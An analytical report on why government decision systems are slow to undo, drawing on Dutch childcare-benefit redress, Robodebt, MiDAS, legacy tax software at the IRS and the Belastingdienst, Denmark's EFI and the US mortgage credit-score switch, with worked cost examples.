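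About 69,500 parents had registered by the deadline at the end of 2023, according to a progress report in Officiële Bekendmakingen, the government's official publications. The redress agency had assessed practically all of them by the end of 2025, according to a government letter published by the Eerste Kamer, the Dutch senate. The government said in further answers (Eerste Kamer, 2026) that about 60% of the recognised parents had received exactly €30,000 and the others had received more. Payments averaged about €40,400 and totalled more than €1.7 billion, which implies about 42,000 recognised parents. The total excludes compensation for additional damage.

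Paying a flat sum of €30,000 saves the agency from calculating every loss but makes mistakes about eligibility expensive. In June 2026 the newspaper NRC, citing seven people closely involved in the assessments, reported that the ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. According to Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026), senior officials and politicians ignored internal warnings, and the mistakes delayed help for real victims.

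If NRC's sources are right, almost half of the recognised parents did not qualify, at a cost of at least €600 million. In July the responsible minister described this only as "possible" overcompensation (Ministerie van Financiën, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën*, 2026). The ministry is not asking for the money back.

Most of the remaining work is on claims for additional damage, which parents can make if their losses exceeded what they received. 1848.nl's *Voortgangsrapportage hersteloperatie toeslagen over de periode januari t/m juni 2026* (2026), a government progress report, describes a claims route called MijnHerstel that opened only last winter. A foundation runs another route and completes about 300 claims a month. It would need to complete at least 675 a month for every entitled parent to have an offer by the end of 2027, according to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel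 dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in* (2026).

The government is also still working on the rules. In October 2026 it sent parliament a bill that would set out the steps and deadlines for parents and municipalities (Enneking, 2026, *Kabinet wil regels hersteloperatie toeslagenaffaire verduidelijken*). The number of people entitled to money may grow, because on 25 November 2026 a court in The Hague held the state liable for harm to the children of an affected parent. Three members of parliament have asked the government about the ruling (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

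### Flat payments or individual proof

The three cases differ greatly in size, but redress takes about equally long in all of them.

| Procedure | Time in operation | People | Time from the stop to the last payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | 4 years 4 months | 433,000 with unlawful debts | At least 8½ years (expected) |
| MiDAS | 1 year 11 months | About 40,000 falsely accused | About 8½ years |
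| Dutch childcare benefits | About 6 years, from the start of the risk model to the end of the rule | About 42,000 recognised | At least 8 years (target) |

MiDAS affected less than a tenth as many people as Robodebt, yet compensating them still took more than eight years. The number of wrong decisions therefore cannot be the main reason for the delay, at least in these cases. These cases are all major scandals, however, and smaller errors that an agency corrects quietly may take far less time.

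The time needed to undo the decisions depended heavily on how much each person had to prove. Australia refunded most of the money within months because nobody had to prove anything. Compensating people for illness and distress will take until at least 2028, because somebody has to read each claim and judge whether a debt contributed to the harm. This work is also expensive, with an administration budget of up to $60 million, or about $480 for each registered claimant, when many claimants will receive $1,750 or less.

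Governments can avoid most of this work by paying everyone the same amount. But if the amount is large, they need a reliable way to decide who qualifies, as the Dutch experience suggests. A small amount will fall far short of the worst losses.

### Why every month of operation makes redress harder

The number of wrong decisions that an agency will have to correct follows from a simple multiplication:

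wrong decisions = decisions per month × error rate × months in operation

An agency that makes 2,000 decisions a month and gets 5% of them wrong accumulates 100 wrong decisions every month. If nothing else changed, redress after five years would take ten times as much work as redress after six months. In practice the work can grow faster because records disappear as employers close, banks delete old statements, and people throw away payslips.

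Suppose correcting a case takes 3 hours if the records still exist and 15 hours if staff have to reconstruct them. Suppose also that all records disappear after two years, and that the agency starts correcting cases on the day it switches the system off.

| Months in operation | Wrong decisions | Records available | Records gone | Hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 600 | 600 | 0 | 1,800 |
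| 24 | 2,400 | 2,400 | 0 | 7,200 |
| 60 | 6,000 | 2,400 | 3,600 | 61,200 |

Running the system ten times as long makes its decisions 34 times as much work to correct. Past decisions therefore start getting harder to correct on the first day, even if the software stays easy to switch off.

Waiting after the switch-off has a similar effect. Suppose the agency stops the system after 24 months but then spends two years in court, arguing that it owes nothing. It makes no new mistakes in that time, but the records for all 2,400 cases disappear, and the work rises from 7,200 hours to 36,000.

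The example also leaves out the work of finding the wrong decisions. The agency does not know which 100 of each month's 2,000 decisions are wrong, so it may have to check them all. Australia largely avoided this problem because every debt that relied on averaging alone was invalid.

The same multiplication gives a rough estimate of how many people received debts because of the delay in stopping Robodebt. If the scheme had issued debts to its 433,000 people at an even pace, it would have reached about 8,300 a month. Ending it at the start of 2017, when the royal commission thought the government should have acted, would then have spared around 280,000 of them. The true number could be well above or below this, since the scheme began as a pilot and did not run at an even pace.

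Missing records were a problem from the start of Robodebt, which was used to look for overpayments as far back as the 2010–11 financial year. Someone disputing a debt might need payslips more than five years old. The *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) recommended bringing back a six-year limit on legal action to recover such debts. Such a limit also protects the agency by keeping it from making claims that neither side can check any more.

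The same problem returned when victims claimed compensation. One person who objected to the second Australian settlement said that people in severe hardship often could not afford a doctor at the time, so they have no medical evidence now. Beach expected the administrator to take a sensible approach to missing documents. In the Netherlands, the costs of Stichting Gelijkwaardig Herstel, the foundation that handles the 300 claims a month, are above its original estimate, partly because of the large number of documents the ministry wants as proof of damage, according to a board member. The Ministerie van Financiën's *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Financiën* (2026) shows that the government was still reporting to parliament in March of that year on its progress in giving parents their own files.

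### The algorithmic imprint

Researchers call the effects that outlast a system its algorithmic imprint. The imprint includes losses, such as a lost home, that remain after the agency has corrected a case.

Some Dutch families caught up in the scandal also had children taken into care. EenVandaag's *Woede bij ouders en kinderen toeslagenaffaire* (2026) describes one family whose daughters, aged 12 and 13, had only recently moved back home, almost seven years after the all-or-nothing rule ended. The government had promised to reassess the files of all such children, but in September 2026 it emerged that this would not happen for now.

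Even in a full reassessment, it would be hard to separate the effects of a childcare debt from whatever else was happening in a family. The debt can lead to stress, arrears and conflict, but the family may have had some of these problems already. A government that pays only for proven harm will therefore probably miss much of the harm the debt caused.

Some people died by suicide after receiving Robodebt notices. Australia's second Robodebt settlement includes a new category for people who were close to someone if a false debt contributed to that person's death. They cannot take a fixed payment, and each must show that the relationship was close, that the debt materially contributed to the death, and that the death contributed to a recognised psychiatric illness of their own.

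## Why do tax and benefit systems stay in use for decades?

Tax and benefit systems stay in use for decades partly because of lock-in, since replacing a system tends to cost more the longer it runs, and partly because of ordinary budget neglect, as governments keep putting off the expense. The two causes are hard to tell apart because both leave an agency with old software and missed deadlines.

Governments can seldom realistically switch off a tax or benefit system, because the state needs the tax and claimants need the money. The most important reversals for these systems are restoring a working alternative, which usually means building a new system, and changing the rule that the old system applies.

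### How switching costs build up

Parliaments change tax and benefit law every year, and programmers usually add the new rules to the existing code. Suppose a benefits program gains 20 rules a year. After the first year there are 190 pairs of rules that might affect each other, as when a housing allowance counts as income for a childcare allowance. After 30 years there are 600 rules and 179,700 pairs. In most pairs, neither rule affects the other, but if nobody recorded the exceptions, the people building a replacement have to find them by reading and testing the code. The Dutch child benefit and tax systems became hard to untangle in this way.

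Other programs also come to rely on the old one through interfaces, agreed formats for passing data between programs. A new system has to reproduce every interface, or somebody has to change the program at the other end. More than 60,000 employees of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US federal tax agency, use a case system every day that takes data from the agency's master files and sends updates back, according to the US Treasury's *FY 2027 Internal Revenue Service Capital Investment Plan*.

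The people who know the code are also getting older. The US Treasury describes new IRS staff as increasingly unfamiliar with the old programming languages, and most of the staff who know them could already retire. Newcomers can learn the languages, but they learn from the same few experts the agency needs to replace the system.

Contracts with suppliers also make systems harder to replace. If the company that wrote a system owns the code, the agency cannot simply hand it to a competitor. Even if the agency owns the code, the company's staff may be the only people who understand it, which strengthens the company's position when the contract is up for renewal. The *State of digital government review* (2025), by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, found that 55% of the £26 billion the British public sector spent on digital technology in 2023 went to contractors, service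 providers and consultants, and less than 20% to permanent staff. Only 28% of the people surveyed thought their organisation could keep proper track of its suppliers' performance.

The most daunting part of replacing a benefits system is the switch itself. An agency cannot close for a month while it changes systems, so it may run the old and new programs side by side and compare the results. If it pays a million people a week and the programs disagree about 0.5% of them, staff have 5,000 payments to investigate every week, and they can't assume that either program is always right. If the agency switches before it has resolved these differences, some people won't be able to pay their rent.

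A manager who keeps the old system for another year avoids the risk of replacing it and leaves that risk to a successor. DSIT found that British public bodies give their leaders little reward for making services more reliable or reducing risk.

The obstacles to replacing a system grow at different speeds. Rules and interfaces accumulate gradually, but a bad contract can make an agency dependent on its supplier from the first day, and one round of early retirement can remove most of the people who know the code. Systems therefore don't become hard to replace at any particular age.

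### Sixty years of the Individual Master File

The IRS stores and processes individuals' tax data with a program called the Individual Master File, which is more than 60 years old, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *The IRS Must Accelerate Modernization of Its Critical Legacy Systems*. The union, an advocacy group, quotes federal auditors on an unnamed Treasury system, probably this one, that is written in COBOL, an early business language, and in assembly language. Assembly code is hard to read, and it is hard to move to another machine because it consists of instructions for one type of processor.

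The IRS first tried to replace the file with the Customer Account Data Engine (CADE), which it abandoned in 2009. A successor, CADE 2, has moved taxpayer data to modern storage, but replacing the code that processes the data is taking longer.

A series of programs called runs processes the file. The early runs prepare each transaction before it reaches a taxpayer's account. In the 2025 fiscal year the IRS converted runs 6 to 11 to Java, a widely used modern language, and put them into service. A new processing engine has also carried out two critical later runs since mid-2025. For 2026 and 2027, the US Treasury plans to finish moving runs 2 to 11 and to begin work on the runs that finalise accounts and on the store that holds those accounts. The IRS is only now starting on some of the central parts, seventeen years after it gave up on its first replacement.

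During the conversion, other staff have to keep changing the old program to match the law, including a large tax act passed in 2025. The IRS has used AI tools to improve some of the new Java code, but not yet on a large enough scale to show whether they can shorten a project like this one.

In the 2025 fiscal year, the IRS spent about $194 million on developing its tax account systems, a group that includes the Individual Master File, and $98 million on running them. Spending twice as much on changing the systems as on operating them suggests that the delay is not simply due to an unwillingness to pay. The project also needs stable leadership and staff who know the old code. GAO, the US Government Accountability Office, found that the IRS had seven different commissioners in 2025 up to August. The agency also had to collect equipment from about 20,100 employees who accepted an offer to resign,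 though it is unclear how many of them knew the old code.

The file still works. The US Treasury reports that the computing infrastructure that the tax systems run on has gone three filing seasons in a row without an outage. The main arguments for replacing the file are that it is slow to change and that in a few years nobody may be able to change it.

### How much old software do governments run?

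A legacy system is old software that is still in use and is costly or risky to change. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology estimated that 28% of systems in British central government departments were legacy in 2024, up from 26% a year earlier. In police forces and hospital trusts, the share ranged from 10% to 70%. The rise in central government may only reflect better counting, because most public bodies have no complete list of their legacy systems. The Government Digital Service planned to start collecting fuller data in autumn 2026, according to its *Understanding our digital systems*.

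Maintaining this software takes about half of all central government spending on IT, according to City AM's *Taxpayers on the hook over ‘dangerously outdated’ government IT systems*. The National Audit Office's *Digital transformation in government* (2023) counted 11 government-wide digital strategies in 25 years, all of which tried to address legacy systems. The Police National Computer, which holds criminal records, dates from 1974.

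US federal agencies spend more than $100 billion a year on IT. GAO's *Critical Actions Needed to Urgently Address IT Acquisition and Management Challenges* (2025) adds that for decades these investments have too often failed, run late or gone over budget. According to Brody's news summary in *GAO*, the ten federal systems that GAO's auditors listed in 2019 as most in need of modernisation were between eight and 51 years old, so the oldest is now about 58 if it is still running.

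The British and American figures are not comparable, because one is a share of all systems and the other covers only the ten most urgent cases. Neither shows how many of the systems make decisions about people.

### Box 3 and the missing programmers

Box 3 of the Dutch income tax covers savings and investments. Since 2001 the tax administration, the Belastingdienst, has taxed them on an assumed return, a percentage of their value, regardless of what the owner actually earned. In *Wet werkelijk rendement box 3* (2025), its test of whether a new system would work, the Belastingdienst acknowledged that this method is simple for everyone but less fair.

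In 2021 the Dutch Supreme Court found the assumed return untenable. The government adjusted the percentages to match different kinds of assets more closely and started preparing a tax on real returns. After two more Supreme Court rulings in June 2024, the government had to let taxpayers show that they had earned less than the assumed return.

This stopgap is expensive because people use it only in bad years. Suppose Joris owns €100,000 in shares and the assumed return is 6%. He earns 2% in the first year and 10% in the second. For simplicity, the value of his shares stays at €100,000.

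| | First year | Second year | Total income taxed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real return | €2,000 | €10,000 | €12,000 |
| Assumed return | €6,000 | €6,000 | €12,000 |
| Assumed return, or real return if lower | €2,000 | €6,000 | €8,000 |

Either method alone would tax €12,000, but the combination taxes only €8,000. The government therefore loses money every year it keeps the old rule.

The Netherlands has repeatedly failed to replace its box 3 tax on schedule. The new tax was to start in 2025, then in 2026 and then in 2027, according to Welingelichte Kringen's *Box 3 blijft nog jaren staan* (2026). In December 2024 the Ministerie van Financiën moved the date to 2028 and expected the extra year to cost about €2.25 billion in revenue.

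That postponement happened mainly because the tax administration had to correct past tax bills, which required 1,757 full-time posts over three years and unplanned IT work. It gave this work priority and did not have enough people left to build the new system in time.

The same IT staff were also trying to phase out Cool:Gen, an outdated programming tool on which part of the income tax software depends. The new tax had to wait until they had largely finished, or they would have had to build parts of it in the old software and then again in the new. But redress had also taken many of them off that work. In July 2025 the Ministerie van Financiën explained that hiring would not help, because too few people knew Cool:Gen. The administration had already expanded its IT capacity for income tax by 60% since 2021 and could not train newcomers any faster.

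Correcting past decisions and changing the rule thus competed for the same programmers. The longer the old rule stays in force, the more tax bills need correcting, which can leave fewer programmers free to replace the rule.

Lack of IT capacity is only part of the explanation. The Ministerie van Financiën found that the tax administration could have introduced either of two simpler taxes in 2027 if the lower house had passed a law by June 2025: a general wealth tax, or a tax on the yearly growth in value of all assets, including those the owner had not sold. The government made the reasonable but political judgment that it would be unwise to rush through a temporary system.

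Politics also delayed the next date. The bill before the Senate would have taxed the yearly growth of most assets. After criticism in both houses, the cabinet asked the Senate in June 2026 to wait and consider the bill together with amendments. The amending bill taxes the profit on shares and similar investments only when people sell them. For two years, the tax administration would have to run this alongside a growth tax on a few other assets. In its *Novelle uitbreiding vermogenswinstbelasting box 3* (2026), the Raad van State, the government's main legal adviser, said this would require an extra 252 full-time posts and about €31 million. It reported that the tax administration considered the change unworkable for 2028, and advised the cabinet to start again and introduce a single new system in 2030.

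The cabinet chose 2029 instead, according to Nieuws.nl's *Eerenberg* (2026). Finance minister Eelco Heinen wanted to end a problem that, in his words, the government had been dragging along for fifteen years. He said the main difficulty was now at the banks, which have to supply the data. The revised plan costs the treasury a net €17.6 billion up to 2040, but Heinen argued that the Senate would otherwise have rejected the bill, leaving a larger shortfall (Nieuws.nl's *Heinen* (2026)).

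The lower house approved the change on 12 November 2026, as Nieuws.nl's *Tweede Kamer stemt in met box 3-belasting op vermogenswinst* (2026) reported. The Senate plans to debate it on 14 and 15 December, according to the Eerste Kamer's *Nieuws uit de commissies van 1 december 2026* (2026). If the change passes and the date holds, the rule will have changed more than seven years after the first Supreme Court ruling.

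That date is still uncertain. At a Senate hearing in November, the tax administration's director for box 3 called 2029 realistic if the government could solve the problems that banks and tax advisers had raised (Eerste Kamer, *Deskundigenbijeenkomst over novelle box 3*, 2026). His staff would have to build two systems and then convert them again in 2030. The banks asked the government to avoid this.

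### What it cost Denmark to switch off EFI

Denmark stopped a faulty system much sooner but had no replacement. Its tax agency, SKAT, began introducing a system called EFI in September 2013 to automate the collection of unpaid taxes, fines and other public debts. The government closed it in 2015 after serious errors, including illegal collection, according to *The development of a new tax recovery system (PSRM)*, a report by the national auditor, Rigsrevisionen.

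SKAT had hoped that EFI would save 315 staff-years of work, but Rigsrevisionen found that SKAT had to postpone the full launch several times. In 2015 the consulting firm Accenture spent about seven months examining EFI and a connected system. According to DKNYT's *Rapport*, a draft of Accenture's report described faults so fundamental that they could never be repaired. Automated collection stopped that September.

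The system was switched off quickly, but building an alternative took much longer. In 2022, seven years after the switch-off, the debt collection agency recovered 12.6 billion kroner and credited a new system called PSRM, according to The Local's *Denmark uses new method to collect debt from public* (2023).

Correcting EFI's past decisions was also slow. The agency had to check two years of collections for debts that had been too old to collect legally. Gældsstyrelsen's *In case of debt collection errors* set a deadline of May 2018 just for telling people that the agency was looking into their cases.

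By 2019, people and companies owed the Danish state 117 billion kroner, and SKAT expected never to recover most of it. The Local's *Tax authority woes leave Danish state out of pocket by billions* (2019) quotes an economics professor who named the problems with EFI as a key reason.

The cost of removing EFI is only some unknown part of the 117 billion kroner. The total also includes debts from before 2015, debts of people who could never have paid, and money that EFI would have failed to collect if it had stayed in use. A fair estimate of the cost would compare what Denmark collected after the switch-off with what the faulty system could have collected legally, which may not have been much.

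In 2016 the tax minister also demanded 692 million kroner in compensation from the supplier, the IT company KMD, while accepting that SKAT shared the blame (The Copenhagen Post's *Danish tax authority demands huge compensation figure from IT firm* (2016)).

Removing EFI was expensive mainly because Denmark had no other way to collect debts automatically. The system was too new to have accumulated decades of undocumented rules. A system with no fallback can therefore be expensive to remove as soon as it takes over the work. Denmark was still probably right to stop using EFI, since the alternative was to keep collecting money illegally.

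### Telling lock-in from neglect

Lock-in and neglect call for different remedies. A neglected system needs a budget, but replacing a locked-in one may take ten years even with a large budget. Four kinds of evidence would help distinguish lock-in from neglect.

| Evidence | Expected under lock-in | Expected under neglect |
|---|---|---|
| The agency gets more money | The completion date hardly moves | The completion date moves forward |
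| A careful estimate of the switching cost | It exceeds what the agency would gain | It is lower than the gain, or nobody has made one |
| Similar agencies with larger budgets | They are stuck as well | They have replaced their systems |
| Switching costs over time | They rise even with good maintenance | They rise mainly where maintenance was poor |

Box 3 is the clearest case for the first test. The Dutch government expected to lose about €2.25 billion from a one-year delay, yet it still could not get the system it wanted any sooner. That suggests a real shortage of capacity, at least between 2024 and 2026. It also shows a weakness in measuring the reversal window by cost alone, because the government was willing to pay but the people it needed were not available in time at any price.

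The IRS also seems more locked in to its existing systems than neglected, given how much it spends on development. Lock-in doesn't fully explain its recent staff losses, which were partly the government's choice.

There is strong evidence of neglect in Britain. DSIT found that 28% of the legacy systems in the highest risk category had no funding for repairs. Every organisation it profiled said it had too little money to deal with old technology, and most said budgets favoured new programmes over improving existing ones. The other 72% of the riskiest systems had at least some funding. Some of these may be locked in, while others may be partway through repair.

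A staff shortage may or may not be something that more money can fix. Half of the British public sector's recruitment campaigns for digital and data staff failed in 2024, up from 22% in 2019. Technical architects there earn 35% less than in the private sector, so higher pay would presumably fill some of the posts, but it could not produce many people who already know a particular 40-year-old program.

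An agency that neglects to replace a system can also become locked into it. Suppose replacement would gain the agency €30 million. It would cost €20 million while three programmers who understand the code still work there, but €50 million after they retire. If the agency waits until then, replacement will cost more than it gains. Someone who looks only at the later figures would conclude that keeping the system is sensible.

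To notice a change in the cost of switching systems, an agency would have to estimate that cost every few years and keep the old estimates. Most British public bodies do not have a full list of their legacy systems, so few can have such a record.

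## Why did it take twelve years to begin replacing one mortgage credit score?

Even a procedure whose code is in good order can be slow to replace if other organisations have built their systems around its output. In the US mortgage market, lenders, insurers and investors all relied on a single credit score called Classic FICO. The government started work on replacing it in 2014, but lenders could not use a different score until May 2026. Coordinating so many organisations explains part of the delay, mainly after 2022. Legislation and testing took up the earlier years.

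### How a private score sets a public price

A credit score is a number that estimates how likely someone is to fall behind on debts, based on records of past borrowing and repayment. Three private credit bureaus (Equifax, Experian and TransUnion) keep the records, and a separate company, FICO, designed the Classic FICO formula.

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy mortgages from lenders, bundle them into bonds and guarantee the payments to investors. Both companies have been under federal control since 2008, and the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) regulates them, so their choice of credit score is a government matter. According to their *Enterprise Credit Score Models and Credit Reports Initiative Partner Playbook* (2026), they required Classic FICO scores for nearly 30 years. Lenders could not use a different score for loans they wanted to sell to the two companies.

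Each bureau's records produce a separate score. The companies use the middle of a borrower's three scores or, if several people borrow together, the lowest of their middle scores. Suppose Ana has scores of 690, 710 and 725, and her husband Ben has 655, 668 and 700. The score used for their loan is 668. If they borrow $300,000 to buy a home worth $375,000, the fee in Fannie Mae's *Loan-Level Price Adjustment Matrix* (2026) is 1.875%, or $5,625. With Ana's 710, it would be 1.375%, or $4,125. The lender pays the fee and usually passes it on to the borrower.

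Until November 2025, a loan that went through Fannie Mae's underwriting software needed a credit score of at least 620. Since then, the score has mainly affected the loan's price.

### From the first attempt to a choice of scores

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2014 | FHFA and the two companies begin work on new score requirements |
| 2018 | The Credit Score Competition Act requires FHFA to set up a process for validating score models |
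| November 2020 | FHFA approves Classic FICO for continued use |
| 2022 | FHFA validates two newer models, VantageScore 4.0 and FICO Score 10T |
| July 2024 | The companies publish historical VantageScore data |
| January 2025 | FHFA postpones the change indefinitely |
| July 2025 | FHFA announces that lenders may choose VantageScore or Classic FICO |
| April 2026 | The companies announce a limited rollout of VantageScore |
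| July 2026 | The companies publish historical FICO 10T data |
| September 2026 | The companies open VantageScore to all approved lenders |
| October 2026 | A common price table takes effect for both scores |

The three credit bureaus jointly own VantageScore. Both newer models use changes in a person's balances over time (trended data) and rent payments where records exist.

The common price table is the least well documented step. Fannie Mae's tables of 9 September 2026 still listed separate fees for the two scores, and a borrower needed a VantageScore 20 points higher than a Classic FICO score to get the same fee. Later that month FHFA's director, Bill Pulte, announced on the social network X that there would be a single table. Bolivar (2026), in *Pulte targets FICO ‘monopolies’ while lenders shift to VantageScore*, reports that it applies to loans settled or issued from 1 October. Sinnock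 (2026), in *GSEs, Rocket give lenders new reasons to adopt VantageScore*, also reports that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had unified their pricing.

Lenders can now choose either score for each loan, but Fannie Mae does not yet accept FICO 10T, according to its *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative*. FHFA plans to pilot that model in December 2027, then open it to general use and retire Classic FICO in September 2028 (Baynes, 2026, *FHFA clears the decks for FICO 10T implementation and Classic FICO retirement*). These dates are only targets (Once, 2026, *FHFA sets target of September 2028 for full rollout of FICO 10T*). The government took twelve years to put a working alternative into use and expects to need about fourteen to retire the old score.

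It is unclear how many loans use the new score. VantageScore's share of loans bundled into bonds was 5% in September and more than 20% in October, according to its own figures in Rodriguez (2026), *VantageScore captures over 20% of mortgage securitization market*. But its reported share was more than 9% from May to August, when only about 50 lenders could use the score. It would be odd for the share to drop to 5% in the month when all lenders gained access, so the figures may not measure the same thing. Fannie Mae reports that 37% of September applications in its underwriting software included a VantageScore, but an application can include both scores.

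### What had to change before a lender could switch

Fannie Mae cannot sensibly set a fee for a VantageScore of 700 until it knows how often borrowers with that score default. Mortgages can take years to go wrong, so instead of waiting for new loans, the companies published the VantageScores of borrowers whose loans they had already bought, starting with loans from April 2013. Analysts could then compare the scores with what happened to the loans. The companies could not do the same for FICO 10T until FICO agreed to terms in December 2025.

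Fannie Mae's Desktop Underwriter and Freddie Mac's Loan Product Advisor are underwriting programs that assess whether a loan qualifies for purchase. Lenders could not use VantageScore until each company had updated its program. When Fannie Mae opened the score to all lenders, it still required Classic FICO for loans that staff assessed by hand, according to its *VantageScore 4.0 Broad Lender Availability* (2026). Fannie Mae has since lifted that restriction.

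A lender that can order a VantageScore still cannot quote the borrower a reliable rate without a price table showing the fee. The fee depends on the historical data.

Mortgage insurers, which cover part of the loss if a borrower with a small deposit defaults, also needed a table, because they must hold more assets against loans with lower scores. On 29 July 2026, almost three months after the rollout began, Fannie Mae's *Private Mortgage Insurer Eligibility Requirements Guidance 2026-01* (2026) added a separate table for VantageScore loans.

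**Data formats.** Lenders send loans to both companies in a standard file. In September 2023 the companies published a new version that could hold several scores for one loan, but by April 2026 they had still not decided how to support multiple scores. As a workaround, they let lenders send one score in the existing format, with a code marking it as a VantageScore.

Investors who buy mortgage bonds use credit scores to estimate losses, so they need to know which model produced each score. Freddie Mac had changed its bond disclosures by November 2025 (*Purchase and Securitization of VantageScore 4.0 Loans*, 2026). Fannie Mae (2026) scheduled a similar change on 26 October 2026 for a different group, the investors who take on part of its credit risk. It could start buying VantageScore 4.0 loans before then because loans reach those investors only after a delay.

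Many lenders process applications with software from outside companies. Those companies need the final specifications before they can update their products, and the lenders then have to test the updates.

Lenders all had to use a credit score that the same buyers, insurers and investors would accept. This shared standard created dependencies similar to those between government registers that supply one another with data, although no lender needed another lender's data.

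Some of these dependencies were less strict than they looked. VantageScore loans went ahead before the insurers had their new table, and Fannie Mae applied the table retroactively to insurance already in force.

### Making the change smaller

An earlier plan required much more at once. In October 2023, FHFA and the two companies set the end of 2025 as the date for lenders to adopt both new scores and for Classic FICO to be retired, according to Inman's *Rollout of new mortgage credit scoring models pushed back* (2025). Freddie Mac's *Credit Score Models and Reports Initiative* (2026) shows that in February 2024 they moved another change to the same date: lenders could then order credit reports from two bureaus instead of three. In January 2025, after industry feedback, FHFA dropped the date without setting another.

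Under the plan that went ahead in 2026, a lender could keep using Classic FICO without changing anything. A lender that chose VantageScore delivered one score, used the same three bureaus and calculated the loan's score in the same way as before.

A single compulsory date is easy to miss because everyone has to be ready for it. Suppose the change depends on six groups that each have an 80% chance of being ready on time. If their delays are unrelated, the chance that all six are ready is 0.8⁶, or about 26%. An optional change can begin with whoever is ready. MBA Newslink's *FHFA, HUD Announce Next Steps for VantageScore 4.0, FICO 10T Adoption* reports that the rollout was to begin with 21 lenders.

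This suggests that the earlier plan's design was partly responsible for the high cost of switching. The smaller plan also achieved less, since it left Classic FICO in place.

### Why the old score remains valid

Keeping Classic FICO lets lenders whose software is not ready continue selling loans. It also provides a fallback if VantageScore predicts defaults badly.

Other parts of the market still ask for Classic FICO. Pennymac, which buys loans from smaller lenders, requires a Classic FICO score as well on the VantageScore loans it buys from them. Lenders have typically submitted new scores alongside Classic FICO for private mortgage bonds, which Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac do not guarantee, according to *S&P prepping for new scores' move to private-label RMBS* (Sinnock, 2026). In June, *Securitized market stepping up preparations for new scores* (Sinnock, 2026) described efforts in the bond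 market to compare the new scores with Classic FICO or to set temporary rating policies until more data arrived.

Everyone has to maintain systems for two scores as long as both are valid. If FHFA keeps to its plan, lenders will choose between VantageScore 4.0 and FICO 10T after September 2028, so there will still be two scores. Each future replacement will need its own data and tables. VantageScore had already released version 5.0 by July 2026 (Finkelstein, 2026, *Over 70 mortgage lenders now signed up for FICO 10T*), so version 4.0 was no longer the company's latest model when most lenders first gained access to it.

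### Coordination, caution or commercial interest?

Coordination explains the delay after 2022 better than the delay before it. The companies surveyed the industry in 2023 and published the new data format later that year. Before 2022, suppliers and investors had no validated replacement to prepare for. The expected difficulty of a change may have discouraged the regulator earlier, but the practical work began only after eight of the twelve years had passed.

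Coordination also tends to be hardest when nobody is in charge, but here FHFA could tell Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac to change the standard they set. In early September 2026, Pulte instructed them to accept VantageScore from every lender, and ABA Banking Journal's *Fannie Mae, Freddie Mac expand VantageScore availability to all lenders* (2026) reports that both did so on 9 September. They could act that quickly only because the software, data and first price tables already existed.

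Regulatory caution accounts for much of the period from 2018 to 2022, when FHFA set up the process that Congress had ordered and the companies tested the models. Some caution was reasonable, because a score that underestimates risk could leave two federally controlled companies with large losses. The later rollout was less careful. It lasted four months, long enough to find software faults but far too short to show whether borrowers will keep paying, so the companies had to rely on the historical data for that.

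FICO had a commercial interest in delay, since every loan sold to the two companies required its score. Pulte accused it of raising the price of a score by 1,800% since 2020, though he was campaigning against the company at the time. *FHFA opens VantageScore 4.0 to all GSE lenders immediately* (Once, 2026) reports that FICO's shares fell by about 20% after his September announcement. The fall indicates how much investors thought the requirement was worth.

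The timing also fits this explanation. FICO agreed to the release of its 10T data five months after FHFA said that lenders could use its competitor's score. While Classic FICO was the only permitted score, FICO had little reason to hurry. But contracts can be slow for ordinary reasons, so the dates alone do not show that FICO stalled.

The credit bureaus gained from VantageScore, which they own, but stood to lose from a move to two credit reports per borrower instead of three. Their shares fell roughly 5% to 9% in September after Pulte said he was seriously considering this. Lenders wanted cheaper scores, and a dispute with FICO over costs continued into December, according to Sexton (2026), in *Credit score cost battle intensifies as lenders ask FICO for more time*.

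### How much better are the new scores?

Doubts about how much the new models would help may also have made delay easier to accept. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac describe both models as more predictive than Classic FICO, but their underwriting software already considers trended data and rent payments directly. A score that includes this information therefore adds less for them than for a lender that looks only at the score.

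Some of the reported savings come from the price tables, and do not show that the new score is more accurate. An executive at the lender United Wholesale Mortgage described borrowers with a Classic FICO score of 642 and a VantageScore of 708. For a $300,000 loan at 80% of the home's value, the fees would be:

| Score and price table | Fee | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Classic FICO 642 | 2.25% | $6,750 |
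| VantageScore 708, separate table | 1.75% | $5,250 |
| VantageScore 708, common table | 1.375% | $4,125 |

The common table alone saves this borrower $1,125, although nothing about the borrower has changed. If VantageScores tend to be higher than Classic FICO scores for the same risk, Fannie Mae is now charging too little for these loans. Borrowers with long credit histories may pay more, because their VantageScore can be lower than their Classic FICO score.

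Letting lenders choose can reduce the fees even if the two scores are equally good. Suppose Carla has a Classic FICO score of 700 and a VantageScore of 720, while David has the reverse. Each borrows $300,000 at 80% of the home's value. If the lender uses the same type of score for both, the fees total $4,125 + $3,750 = $7,875. A lender that picks the higher score for each borrower pays 2 × $3,750 = $7,500. The Dutch stopgap for box 3 loses money in the same way, because taxpayers can use whichever return is lower.

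The consulting firm Milliman has warned that the companies could end up with more risk and lower fees unless they adjust their prices. But *Credit Allocation Shifts as a Result of Lender Choice* (Rossi, 2026), an analysis of 200,000 loans, found that higher fees could push borrowers with scores from 660 to 740 towards government-insured loans, and those above 760 towards private bonds.

Much of this evidence reaches the public through companies that sell scores. VantageScore published an analysis that put the first-year savings from full adoption at nearly $1 billion. This is probably the Deep Future Analytics study that estimated more than $930 million. Once calls that study independent but does not name a funder. FICO's *Industry Concerns* lists Milliman's work and a paper by the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, that compares how well VantageScore and Classic FICO predict default.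 The public is therefore more likely to hear of results that suit one of the sellers, though publishing or listing a study does not prove that a company paid for it. The historical data that Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac have released offer a better test, because researchers with no stake in either score can use them.

### When a score is itself the decision

A shared score also makes it hard to tell who is responsible for a bad result. The lender can blame the score, and the company that calculated it can say that it doesn't make lending decisions.

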